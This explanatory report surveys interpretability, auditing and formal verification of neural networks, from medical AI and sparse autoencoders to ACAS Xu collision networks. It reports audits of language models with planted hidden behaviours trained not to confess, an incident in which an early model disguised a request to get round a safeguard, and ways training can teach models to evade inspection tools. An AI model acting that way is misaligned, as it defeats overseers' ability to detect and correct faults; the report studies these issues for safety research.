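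They would rather have regulators ask how well a device performs when its intended users operate it, and require well-designed clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. For example, a doctor could re-enter a patient's details with a lower blood pressure and see whether the predicted risk falls. This gives accurate information about the program's behaviour without claiming anything about its internal reasoning.

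*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a program's exact reasoning. The paper argues that such explanations can give doctors a better practical grasp of the program, help them justify their decisions, and make doctors and programs more accurate as a team. Researchers can test the claim about accuracy by giving explanations to half the doctors in a trial. Someone who relies on measured performance should be willing to keep any explanation that improves accuracy, even if it misrepresents the program's reasoning. But that improvement would not make the explanation safe to use in an accident investigation.

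Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* argues more generally that people who demand interpretability usually want it as a means to something else, which they may be able to get in another way. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that transparency is not the best way to achieve goals such as fair procedures and decisions that people can contest. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a program misses more heart attacks in women than in men. It can find out directly by counting the missed cases in each group, whereas someone who read the program's rules would still need patient data to work out their effect.

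Sometimes, however, people want to know the rule for its own sake. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates its scarce dialysis machines using a program that predicts kidney damage. Patients who are refused a machine have a claim to know that the hospital followed fair rules fixed in advance. Here Babic and colleagues would use a readable model from the start, even if it were less accurate. The exception also matters for courts and welfare offices, which divide benefits and burdens among people too.

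### Are people any easier to read?

Hospitals and courts already rely on people whose thinking nobody can inspect. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold programs to a higher standard because they overestimate how well people can explain themselves. The paper quotes a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed applicant than for a dishevelled one. A credit checker swayed by clothes would probably mention the applicant's income, and might sincerely believe it was the reason.

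Zerilli and colleagues do want people to have a right to an explanation of a program's decision. They think the explanation should resemble the reasons people give one another, usually a few sentences about what mattered most, and should not describe the program's internal workings. Rudin would object that such an explanation might misstate how the program reached its decision. Zerilli and colleagues would probably answer that a judge's stated reasons may also misstate how the judge decided, and courts still find them useful.

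The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a similar conclusion from researchers who think people only imagine that they understand human decision-makers. The researchers warn that society could lose out if it demands more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people. The magazine adds that there must first be clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

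In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that programs are as transparent as people, but denies that the same amount of transparency is enough for both. Human minds developed slowly and in similar surroundings, so their hidden processes are much alike, and people have long experience of how they go wrong. Programs come from very different data and objectives, and they change quickly. Unlike a prejudiced official, a program may therefore discriminate in a way that nobody has seen before or knows to look for.

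Hill offers no measurements, and unfamiliar errors are not always worse than familiar ones. But his argument is a reason to assume that a program is more likely to have hidden faults than a person with the same test score, because people design tests around the mistakes they expect.

People can also answer questions. A patient can ask a surgeon whether she has considered his other medicines, and she may realise that she forgot. Even if the reason she gives is partly a rationalisation, a colleague can check it against how she treats the next patient. Véliz and colleagues describe a patient and a doctor who receive a recommendation for chemotherapy from an unreadable program. They can't ask it whether it assumes that a longer life is worth more pain. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such a program rank several treatments, with doctors or the program supplying the risks of each, so that the patient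 can choose. This helps, but the ranking may depend on the same hidden assumption.

Responsibility is easier to assign. Durán and Jongsma see no reason why doctors could not be answerable for using a program, just as they are for using MRI scanners they cannot fully explain. This seems fair when a doctor has some way to tell that a result is wrong. If she has none, blaming her will not prevent the next error, and responsibility should fall on whoever tested the program or chose to buy it.

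### What doctors do with the answer

The hospital calculation assumed that doctors act on every result. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that they often won't, and that a less accurate but interpretable program may therefore do patients more good. They cite interviews in which some pathologists said they wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. One said that it "doesn't have to be very accurate". For that job, a pathologist may care more about why the program marked an area than about the program's overall score.

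Experts in particular tend to reject an algorithm's advice, even when following it would give better results. Hatherley and colleagues report that this is more common after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when they find it opaque. Suppose that doctors working without a program would miss 100 of the 500 cases. If they follow the readable program for 90 per cent of patients and use their own judgement for the rest, they miss 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64. The unreadable program beats this only if they follow it for more than 60 per cent of patients. (This assumes that doctors are no better than usual at the cases in which they ignore the program.)

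Hatherley and colleagues conclude that designers may have good reason to make readable programs even if doctors' preference for them is a prejudice. They argue that a preference for accurate black boxes could also be a lethal prejudice, to use London's phrase. They also report a finding in London's favour, from a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields.

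Their objection is strong against anyone who chooses a program by its score on stored records. It is weaker against London, who asks for trials that follow patients, and against Babic and colleagues, who want to know how devices perform when their users operate them. A trial in ordinary hospitals will show little benefit if doctors ignore an unreadable program, and it will show the harm if they trust the program too much, a danger that Véliz and colleagues raise. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly treats opacity as a problem only so far as it threatens two goals: making sure that a model works beyond the data it came from, and helping doctors and machines decide well together. People can measure progress towards both.

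### Software updates and shared mistakes

A trial of aspirin remains informative for decades because the way aspirin works does not change. Véliz and colleagues point out that many algorithms do change as they receive new information. A hospital that installs an update may be using a program that nobody has tested in a trial. The hospital could refuse updates until someone has tested them, but that would also delay corrections.

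Even a program that never changes can become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that learns, correctly, that cancer tends to be more serious in a district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the danger disappears, but the program still rates cancers there as more serious than they are. Some patients have operations they don't need. Nobody notices, because a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks like one the operation saved. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial could expose such an error. A person who could read the program might see that it used the patient's district, and ask whether the factory was still open.

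Drugs also have this problem to some extent. An antibiotic can stop working because bacteria become resistant, even though its molecules stay the same, so doctors keep monitoring resistance. Similar monitoring would suit programs, but an audit that counted only missed cancers would leave out the unnecessary surgery.

Every copy of a program has the same faults, so a second copy won't catch the first one's mistakes. If two doctors each miss 10 per cent of tumours, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of tumours will be missed by both. Two copies of a program that misses 10 per cent will miss the same 10 per cent. The difference is smaller in practice, because some tumours are hard for every doctor to see.

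Hospitals can limit the damage by trying the program on a small group of patients first. In the earlier example, about 50 of 1,000 patients would have the disease. A sound program would miss about four of them, while one with the hidden fault would miss about 19. The hospital would probably notice that many missed cases once the patients became ill. But if the fault appears only with a new type of scanner, and the first hospitals all have the old type, the trial won't reveal it.

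## The view that an unreadable program can be inspected after training

A trial can miss a fault that appears only with a new type of scanner. An engineer who could look inside the program might find it, even if she could never read the whole program. Some researchers would therefore let the search return whichever program performs best, then examine it with special tools.

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) makes this case for language models. He wants developers to have something like an MRI scanner for AI that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. They would scan a model, retrain it to correct a fault and scan it again. Amodei doesn't think a model's behaviour can settle whether it is deceptive. He compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may be informative but is obviously unreliable.

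Amodei would settle for a scan that finds most serious problems, whereas Flint wants an accurate story about every part of a program. In 2025 Amodei was willing to "bet strongly" that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. He considered it too early for governments to require scans, because nobody could yet say what the law should require of companies.

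### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Some tools explain a program's predictions without examining its internals. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any program. It explains one prediction at a time by running the program on many slightly altered copies of a case and fitting a simple model to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model is usually a weighted sum, and its weights indicate which inputs mattered most near that case.

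The exclusive-or network from the start of this report returns 0.4 for inputs of 0.2 and 0.2. A small increase in either input raises the output by the same amount, so LIME would give each input a weight of +1. The network also returns 0.4 for inputs of 0.8 and 0.8, but there LIME would give each input a weight of −1. Both explanations are correct for nearby inputs. At 0.5 and 0.5, the output is at its peak and falls whether the inputs rise or fall together. The two slopes cancel, so each input gets a weight of about zero. Someone who read those weights might think that neither input mattered, although the inputs completely determine the output.

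SHAP, another popular tool, takes the difference between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. The average output over the four rows of the exclusive-or table is 0.5. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the output is 1 and SHAP assigns +0.25 to each input. When both are 1, the output is 0 and SHAP assigns −0.25 to each. The first input's contribution changes sign even though its value is 1 in both cases.

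Rudin's objection that such explanations may not match the program applies here too. Hatherley and colleagues compare such explanations with idealised models in science, which are useful although not literally true. They cite a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays with a program's help. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the program. With the map, they followed its correct predictions more often and overruled more of its mistakes.

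Other studies they cite are less encouraging. In one, people reported about as much trust after reading empty explanations as after genuine ones. In others, explanations made people more inclined to follow the machine without checking, or made people and program perform worse together than they did without one. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before seeing the program's answer.

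A heat map may help with one X-ray but be little use to an auditor who wants to know whether the program relies on the type of scanner. Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations may fail to expose such accidental correlations. The auditor needs tools that examine the program's internal computation to find them.

### Wheels, cars and superposition

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, was among the first to try to take networks apart systematically, which is now called mechanistic interpretability. According to Amodei, this work began with networks that classify images. Researchers found individual units that responded to recognisable things, such as wheels or cars, and worked out how some of them were connected. For example, a car unit responded when wheel units were active below the place where a car might be, and combined this with other visual signals. Researchers call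 such a connected group a circuit. A description of a circuit is the kind of story Flint asks for, since people can check it against the network's parts.

Language models proved harder. A few of their units had a clear meaning, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The explanation Amodei gives is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. For example, two units could represent three concepts like this:

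| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| a question | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When unit 1 is at −0.5, people have to read the other unit as well to tell whether the text is French or a question. This works only if the text doesn't contain too many of the concepts at once.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that people train to separate the mixed concepts. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give its formula, which for a single token is:

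SAE(h) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

- h is the layer's activity, the list of numbers the model holds at that point for the token. The version of GPT-2 that they study, an early OpenAI language model, has 768 of them.
- W_enc is a table of weights with one row per feature. Multiplying it by h gives every feature a score.
- b_enc is a list of constants, one per feature, that raise or lower those scores.
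- φ sets low scores to zero, often by the same max(0, z) as in the exclusive-or network. A feature whose score is still above zero is active.
- W_dec is a table with one column per feature, holding the pattern of activity that the feature stands for.
- b_dec is a fixed pattern that the autoencoder always adds.

The ≈ means the result should be close to h. There are many more features than numbers in h, but only a few are active for each token because training penalises active features, much as Rudin penalises extra rules. Another language model then generates a label for each feature from the texts that activate it.

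In the two-unit example, the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec can both be the three patterns in the table, with all constants at zero. Suppose the text is strongly French, so the activity is twice the French pattern, or (−1, 1.74). The scores are −1 for dogs, about 2 for French and about −1 for a question. φ keeps only the French score, and W_dec turns it back into (−1, 1.74).

If the text is French and about dogs, the activity is the sum of the two patterns, (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The autoencoder picks the right two features but adds only half of each pattern, which gives (0.25, 0.43), half the real activity. The rest of the model still uses the missing half, and someone who reads only the labels won't know it is there.

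A transcoder has the same formula as an autoencoder but a different training target. Each layer of a language model contains a block that transforms the activity for each token separately. The transcoder receives the block's input and learns to produce the block's output. An autoencoder therefore shows which features are present at one point in the model, while a transcoder shows how the block turns some features into others.

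Researchers can use these substitutes to trace circuits through a language model. In Amodei's example, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. Researchers can also test a feature by changing its strength. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such a test is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

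Researchers are far from identifying all the concepts in a model. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the company has found about 3 per cent of them at most. Ladner and Althoff report that tracing circuits in the actual weights, rather than in substitutes for them, does not yet work for the largest models.

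### Reading out one known quantity

An auditor who knows what to look for can use a simpler tool called a probe, a small model, often a weighted sum, trained to estimate one quantity from a network's activity. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) tested probes on TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it tables in which the answer was always a·b + c. A probe could recover the product a·b from the middle layers, although that number appeared nowhere in the table, and the signal faded in later layers as the network formed the answer.

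The probes were less successful at reading the coefficients of a linear rule. TabPFN takes in a whole table before it makes predictions, and the probes did poorly when the researchers pooled activity from many separate tables. They worked well only when all the rules were in one large table, and they may then have distinguished between the rules without reading the coefficients. A bank using such a network could not assume that a probe checked on last year's loan records would work on this year's.

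### Audits of models with planted faults

To test whether inspection tools can find faults, researchers need models with known faults. In an exercise that Amodei describes and that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, one team deliberately gave a language model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task. Other teams then had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that such tools can contribute to an audit, but the test was favourable because the investigators knew there was something to find. It also involved only one model, so it gives little evidence of how often investigators would succeed.

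*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea on a much larger scale. The researchers made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. Each behaviour appeared in four versions, which combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

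| Tools available to the investigator | Correct behaviour found |
|---|---|
| ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| chat, and having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| chat, and having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| chat, and supplying the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| chat, and adjusting the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the middle three rows, a second model wrote many different prompts for the investigator. None of those methods uses the model's internals. Tools that did use them helped with some of the easier models. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had received the weaker training against confessing, internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat. Among models that had learned from example conversations, the difference was less than one percentage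 point. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

This gives little support to the hope that people can let the search run and inspect the result, but the investigator's limitations may be partly responsible. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent sometimes ignored the tool, mistook noise for a signal, or didn't form a guess from the evidence. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same autoencoder.

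Outside methods also have a limit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of medical models with planted biases. Success without internal tools correlated strongly with how readily a model stated its bias (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Auditors most need to look inside the models that never mention their bias.

### Features in the Claude Mythos Preview system card

Companies already use these tools on commercial models. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The features it found included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b* of the digest describes an automatic system that regularly sampled transcripts during training and checked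 them for features related to deception, distress and awareness of being tested.

Anthropic also used features to interpret particular incidents. In one, a safeguard stopped an early version of the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get round it by disguising the request, but a second safeguard stopped it. Features associated with concealment and manipulation were active during this and similar incidents. Anthropic concluded that the early versions knew they were being deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear.

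If that is right, inspection provided information that the investigators at Hugging Face lacked, since they had to rely on what the agents wrote. But Anthropic examined these episodes because the behaviour already looked suspicious, so these episodes don't show that features would have exposed a problem in a model that behaved well. A feature's label also only summarises the texts that activate it. A feature labelled "concealment" could be active when a model hides something, but also when it detects a safeguard against hiding. To tell these apart, someone would have to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changed.

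### One synonym and the top 20 features

An auditor who reads features needs them to stay much the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff illustrate how this can fail. A request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for that subject, and an auditor blocks it. When a synonym replaces one word, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

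They tested autoencoders and transcoders for five families of small language models, comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a change. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. If two lists of 20 share 15 features, there are 25 different features in all, and the overlap is 15/25 = 0.6. The table gives the average overlap across a model's layers, with the approximate number of shared features in brackets.

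| Model | Tool | One word replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 (11) | 0.13 (5) |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 (18) | 0.54 (14) |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 (18) | 0.54 (14) |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 (15) | 0.31 (9) |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 (16) | 0.44 (12) |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 (16) | 0.38 (11) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 (16) | 0.42 (12) |
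| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 (16) | 0.35 (10) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 (13) | 0.20 (7) |

Swapping one word for a synonym replaced an average of 2 to 9 of the top 20 features. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the autoencoder kept only 8 or 9 of the 20. The researchers did not try every possible rewording, so others could replace more features.

The tools may not be at fault, however. Ladner and Althoff point out that the model itself may also treat the two sentences differently, in which case the features should change. GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed for 21 per cent of the sentences in which one word was replaced with a synonym. Some synonyms also fit badly and change the sentence's meaning.

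To separate the two explanations, Ladner and Althoff measured the gap between a model's activity and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, across a region of activity around the original sentence. In GPT-2 the gap was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones, so the autoencoders caused part of the instability. Retraining one autoencoder on difficult cases lowered the proven upper limit on the gap by about 90 per cent. Even so, they could guarantee survival under rewording for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features, and they attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself.

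They also cite two findings that are harder to attribute to the model. Autoencoders trained on the same model with the same data learned different features. When other researchers trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the feature labels scored about as well as those for trained networks. A convincing label therefore does not prove that the feature corresponds to something the model has learned.

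### Nanda's doubts about detecting deception

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability offered a realistic way to make powerful AI systems reliably safe. By 2025 he no longer expected it to detect deception reliably in systems much more intelligent than people, though he still wanted the research to continue.

Nanda argues that people have noticed the flaws in behavioural tests more readily than the equally serious flaws in inspection. The tools miss concepts and leave part of a model's activity unexplained. Nobody has a known correct explanation of a real model to check against, so it is hard to know when a proposed one is right. Besides its tidy circuits, a model seems to contain many special cases and half-learned patterns. Failing to find a deceptive circuit would prove little, although finding one would be informative,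 and Nanda doesn't know whether understanding 99 per cent of a model would be enough. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools fail to reveal it, and someone who deliberately plants a fault may be able to make it undetectable.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* also points out that describing a circuit is not enough to say what a model believes or intends. An actor playing a liar may speak the same words as a person telling a lie, but the actor isn't trying to mislead the listener. A researcher who had traced every step by which a model produced a false sentence would still need a way to decide whether the model was more like the actor or the liar.

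Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says his team has given up trying to understand models completely and now chooses problems on which researchers can measure whether a method works on current models. He told Wiblin, in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he has become "a big convert to probes", which he calls simple and boring but effective. Wiblin summarises Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, note that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving this work lower priority, a month before Amodei called for more of it.

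Nanda would use inspection as one safeguard among several. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 of every 100 deceptive models. If a probe catches half of the remaining 20, only 10 get through. But if it catches only models that the tests had already caught, it adds nothing, however high its own score. Probes also need little enough computation to run all the time, so developers can use them as a first check and send suspicious cases to slower methods. Nanda's approach fits the evidence from the audits better than Amodei's scan does and is a good reason to build the tools, but it does not justify deploying a program merely because an inspection found nothing.

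### Training against the inspector

Developers could go further and use the inspection during training, as Hubinger and colleagues considered in 2019. The objective might then be:

error on the task + λ × strength of the tool's warning

Training would favor programs that don't set off the tool. This might remove a harmful tendency before the program could hide it, but it could also weaken the tool's warning without removing the tendency.

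The exclusive-or network shows how easily this can happen. Suppose an inspector wants to get rid of the second hidden unit, h2, and the tool gives a warning whenever that unit rises above 0.5. When both inputs are 1, h2 equals 1 and the tool gives a warning. Training could remove h2, but the network would then get that case wrong. It could instead shrink h2 by a factor of ten, using the rescaling described earlier:

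h2 = max(0, 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 − 0.1)

y = h1 − 20·h2

Now h2 never exceeds 0.1 for the four cases, so the warning stops, although the output is unchanged. A better tool would account for the outgoing weight, but in a large network there are many more ways to change the reading without changing the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues produced a similar result on purpose. They trained their models not to reveal the planted behaviours, while including examples that kept those behaviours in place. The models confessed to the behaviours much less often but still showed them, and the stronger version of this training made audits harder. The experiment shows that a model can learn to pass one check while keeping the fault. It doesn't show how often hiding would happen by accident, because developers who wanted to remove a behaviour wouldn't include examples that preserve it.

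Developers can keep one inspection tool out of the training objective and save it for the final inspection. Its result will be less informative if they retrain the model after every warning and release the first version that passes, because they are then selecting for versions that pass that tool too.

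## The view that properties can be proved without reading the program

Some researchers think people can deploy a program they cannot read if a computer has proved that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Their reason is that retraining cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. By contrast, an inspection tool can miss a fault, and a developer who retrains a model until the tool stops giving warnings may only have trained it to evade the tool.

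Nobody has to read the proof either, though it may run to millions of steps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, because the search is hard but confirming that something is a needle is easy. According to the paper, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, and people need to understand only this checker to trust the result. To know what has been proved, they must also understand the specification.

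### Bounds and cases in the exclusive-or network

The exclusive-or network is small enough to show how such a proof works. Let its inputs take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1:

y = max(0, x1 + x2) − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Suppose the specification requires y to stay between 0 and 1. Nobody can test every pair of inputs, so a verifier (a program that tries to prove that another program meets its specification) has to analyze all of them at once.

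The simplest method works out the range of each unit in turn. The sum s = x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so the first hidden unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. The output y is therefore at least 0 − 2×1 = −2 and at most 2 − 2×0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to be useful, because the method treats the two units as if they varied independently. The first unit is 0 only when s is 0, and the second is 1 only when s is 2.

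A verifier can get a tighter result by splitting the problem at s = 1:

- If s is at most 1, the second unit is 0, so y = s, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If s is at least 1, both units pass on their totals, so y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which also lies between 0 and 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the network meets the specification. The same steps work for the rescaled network if its weights are exact, even though its numbers have no obvious meaning.

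This proof needs only one split, because the first unit's total is never negative and only the second unit can switch between passing on its total and returning zero. Each additional unit that can switch may double the number of cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90.

Cleverer methods avoid most of these cases in practice, but probably no method can avoid them for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that checking even simple properties of networks of this kind is NP-complete. They do so by turning a well-known type of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle lists conditions such as "at least one of a, b and c is true" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. One unit can test one condition:

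1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

Each test equals 1 if at least one of its three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up n such tests can reach a total of n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast for every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can.

### An aircraft table compressed into networks

Large airliners carry equipment that warns pilots of possible collisions. Its planned successor, a family of systems called ACAS X, chooses its advice from a table that a computer calculated by optimization. Engineers described encounters between aircraft as a series of situations with uncertain outcomes, and the computer scored each possible piece of advice in each situation. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, gives one of five pieces of horizontal advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5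 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

Each situation consists of seven numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank it by a factor of 180, but it still held 120 million situations with five scores each and needed over 2 gigabytes. The computers already certified for aircraft could hold only about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

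In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained a neural network to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes. Its advice differed from the table's in about 2 per cent of situations. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, however, the network led to 1.27 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. The researchers attribute this to the network's smoother estimates for situations between the table's entries.

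The network took 50 times as long as the table to give advice, so it was replaced with 45 small networks that ran as fast as the table. Each handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. After further adjustments, the small networks and an updated table were practically tied in 10 million simulated encounters, with 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 for the networks and 1.47 for the table. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table.

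Simulations can't rule out bad advice in situations that nobody simulated. Katz and colleagues therefore used their verifier, Reluplex, on an early set of the 45 networks, each of which had 300 hidden units. Reluplex looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the conditions of a property but produces a forbidden output. It treats the network as a system of equations and lets some units temporarily break the rule that their output is max(0, total), then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into cases only after repairing the same unit five times. It also narrows the range of each unit as it searches. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the units, these ranges often determined which case applied to each of the others.

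Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The table simplifies their conditions, and the times are totals for all the networks that Reluplex finished.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other aircraft distant and much slower | "clear" scores better than a fixed limit | proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same as 1 | "clear" is never the worst-scoring advice | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
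| 3. Directly ahead and approaching | never "clear" | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Directly ahead, moving away more slowly | never "clear" | proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Near and approaching from the left | strong right | proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Sufficiently far away | "clear" | proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation | never a strong turn | unfinished for 1 network | – |
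| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "clear" or weak left | false for 1 network | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby, previous advice weak right | strong left | proved for 1 network | 28 hours |
| 10. Far away, previous advice strong left | "clear" | proved for 1 network | 5.5 hours |

The failure of property 8 exposed a real fault, in which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. They judged the failures of property 2 acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may recommend a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. A verifier can find a conflict between a program and its specification, but people still have to decide which is wrong.

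Some of the proved properties are also modest. Property 3 covers aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. Unless their altitudes differ, they will meet in less than a second. The proof shows that the networks never give the all-clear in this situation, but not that the aircraft will miss each other.

ACAS Xu passed a flight test on a NASA aircraft in 2014, two years before the first paper on compressing its table into a network. The networks that Katz and colleagues checked were prototypes. In 2018, Julian and colleagues still called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented", and suggested that proofs might eventually make certification possible.

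### Verifiers since Reluplex

Verifiers have improved a good deal since 2017, partly by replacing ranges with straight lines. In the exclusive-or network, the second hidden unit is max(0, s − 1). For every s from 0 to 2, its value lies on or between two lines:

(s − 1)/2 ≤ max(0, s − 1) ≤ s/2

Since y is s minus twice this unit, y is at least s − s = 0 and at most s − (s − 1) = 1. The lines prove the specification without splitting into cases because they preserve how both units depend on s. A lower line with a different slope would give a looser bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN finds lines that give tight bounds using gradient steps much like those that train networks, and it splits into cases when the lines are not enough.

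α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of an annual contest for verifiers, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams submitted tools, compared with eight the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. The 2026 problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, but also VGG16, a far larger image classifier, and a vision transformer, which belongs to the same broad family of networks as language models.

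The size of the largest network in such a contest is a poor measure of what verifiers can do, because difficulty also depends on the property. Reluplex proved property 4 for 42 networks in three and a half hours but could not settle property 7 for one network of the same size. Property 4 covers a narrow range of situations, whereas property 7 covers every angle and a wide range of distances and speeds.

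Many proofs about image classifiers cover even less. The typical problem is to determine whether any sufficiently small change to one picture would change its label. Katz and colleagues ran the same kind of check on one collision network for five situations. Near two of them, Reluplex found a small change that altered the advice, and near the other three it proved that no change within the range they tried would do so. Such a proof can rule out erratic behaviour near a known case, but it does not show that the original answer was right, and each new picture requires a new proof.

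### Mistakes in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and can be wrong. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. But if every tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the contest will not reveal the mistake.

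Rounding is another source of error, because computers round as they calculate, whereas many verifiers reason about exact numbers. A network can therefore violate a property that a verifier has correctly proved for the version that uses exact numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that only came close to violating a property, so one tool could prove the property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must violate the property exactly before another tool can lose points because of it. But a counterexample with a valid input earns full points even if its output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, so two contradictory answers can still both earn points. Results very close to the limit can also depend on the software that runs the network.

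Reluplex rounds its calculations because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee that a reported proof is valid. Their results for the collision networks are therefore strong evidence rather than strict proofs.

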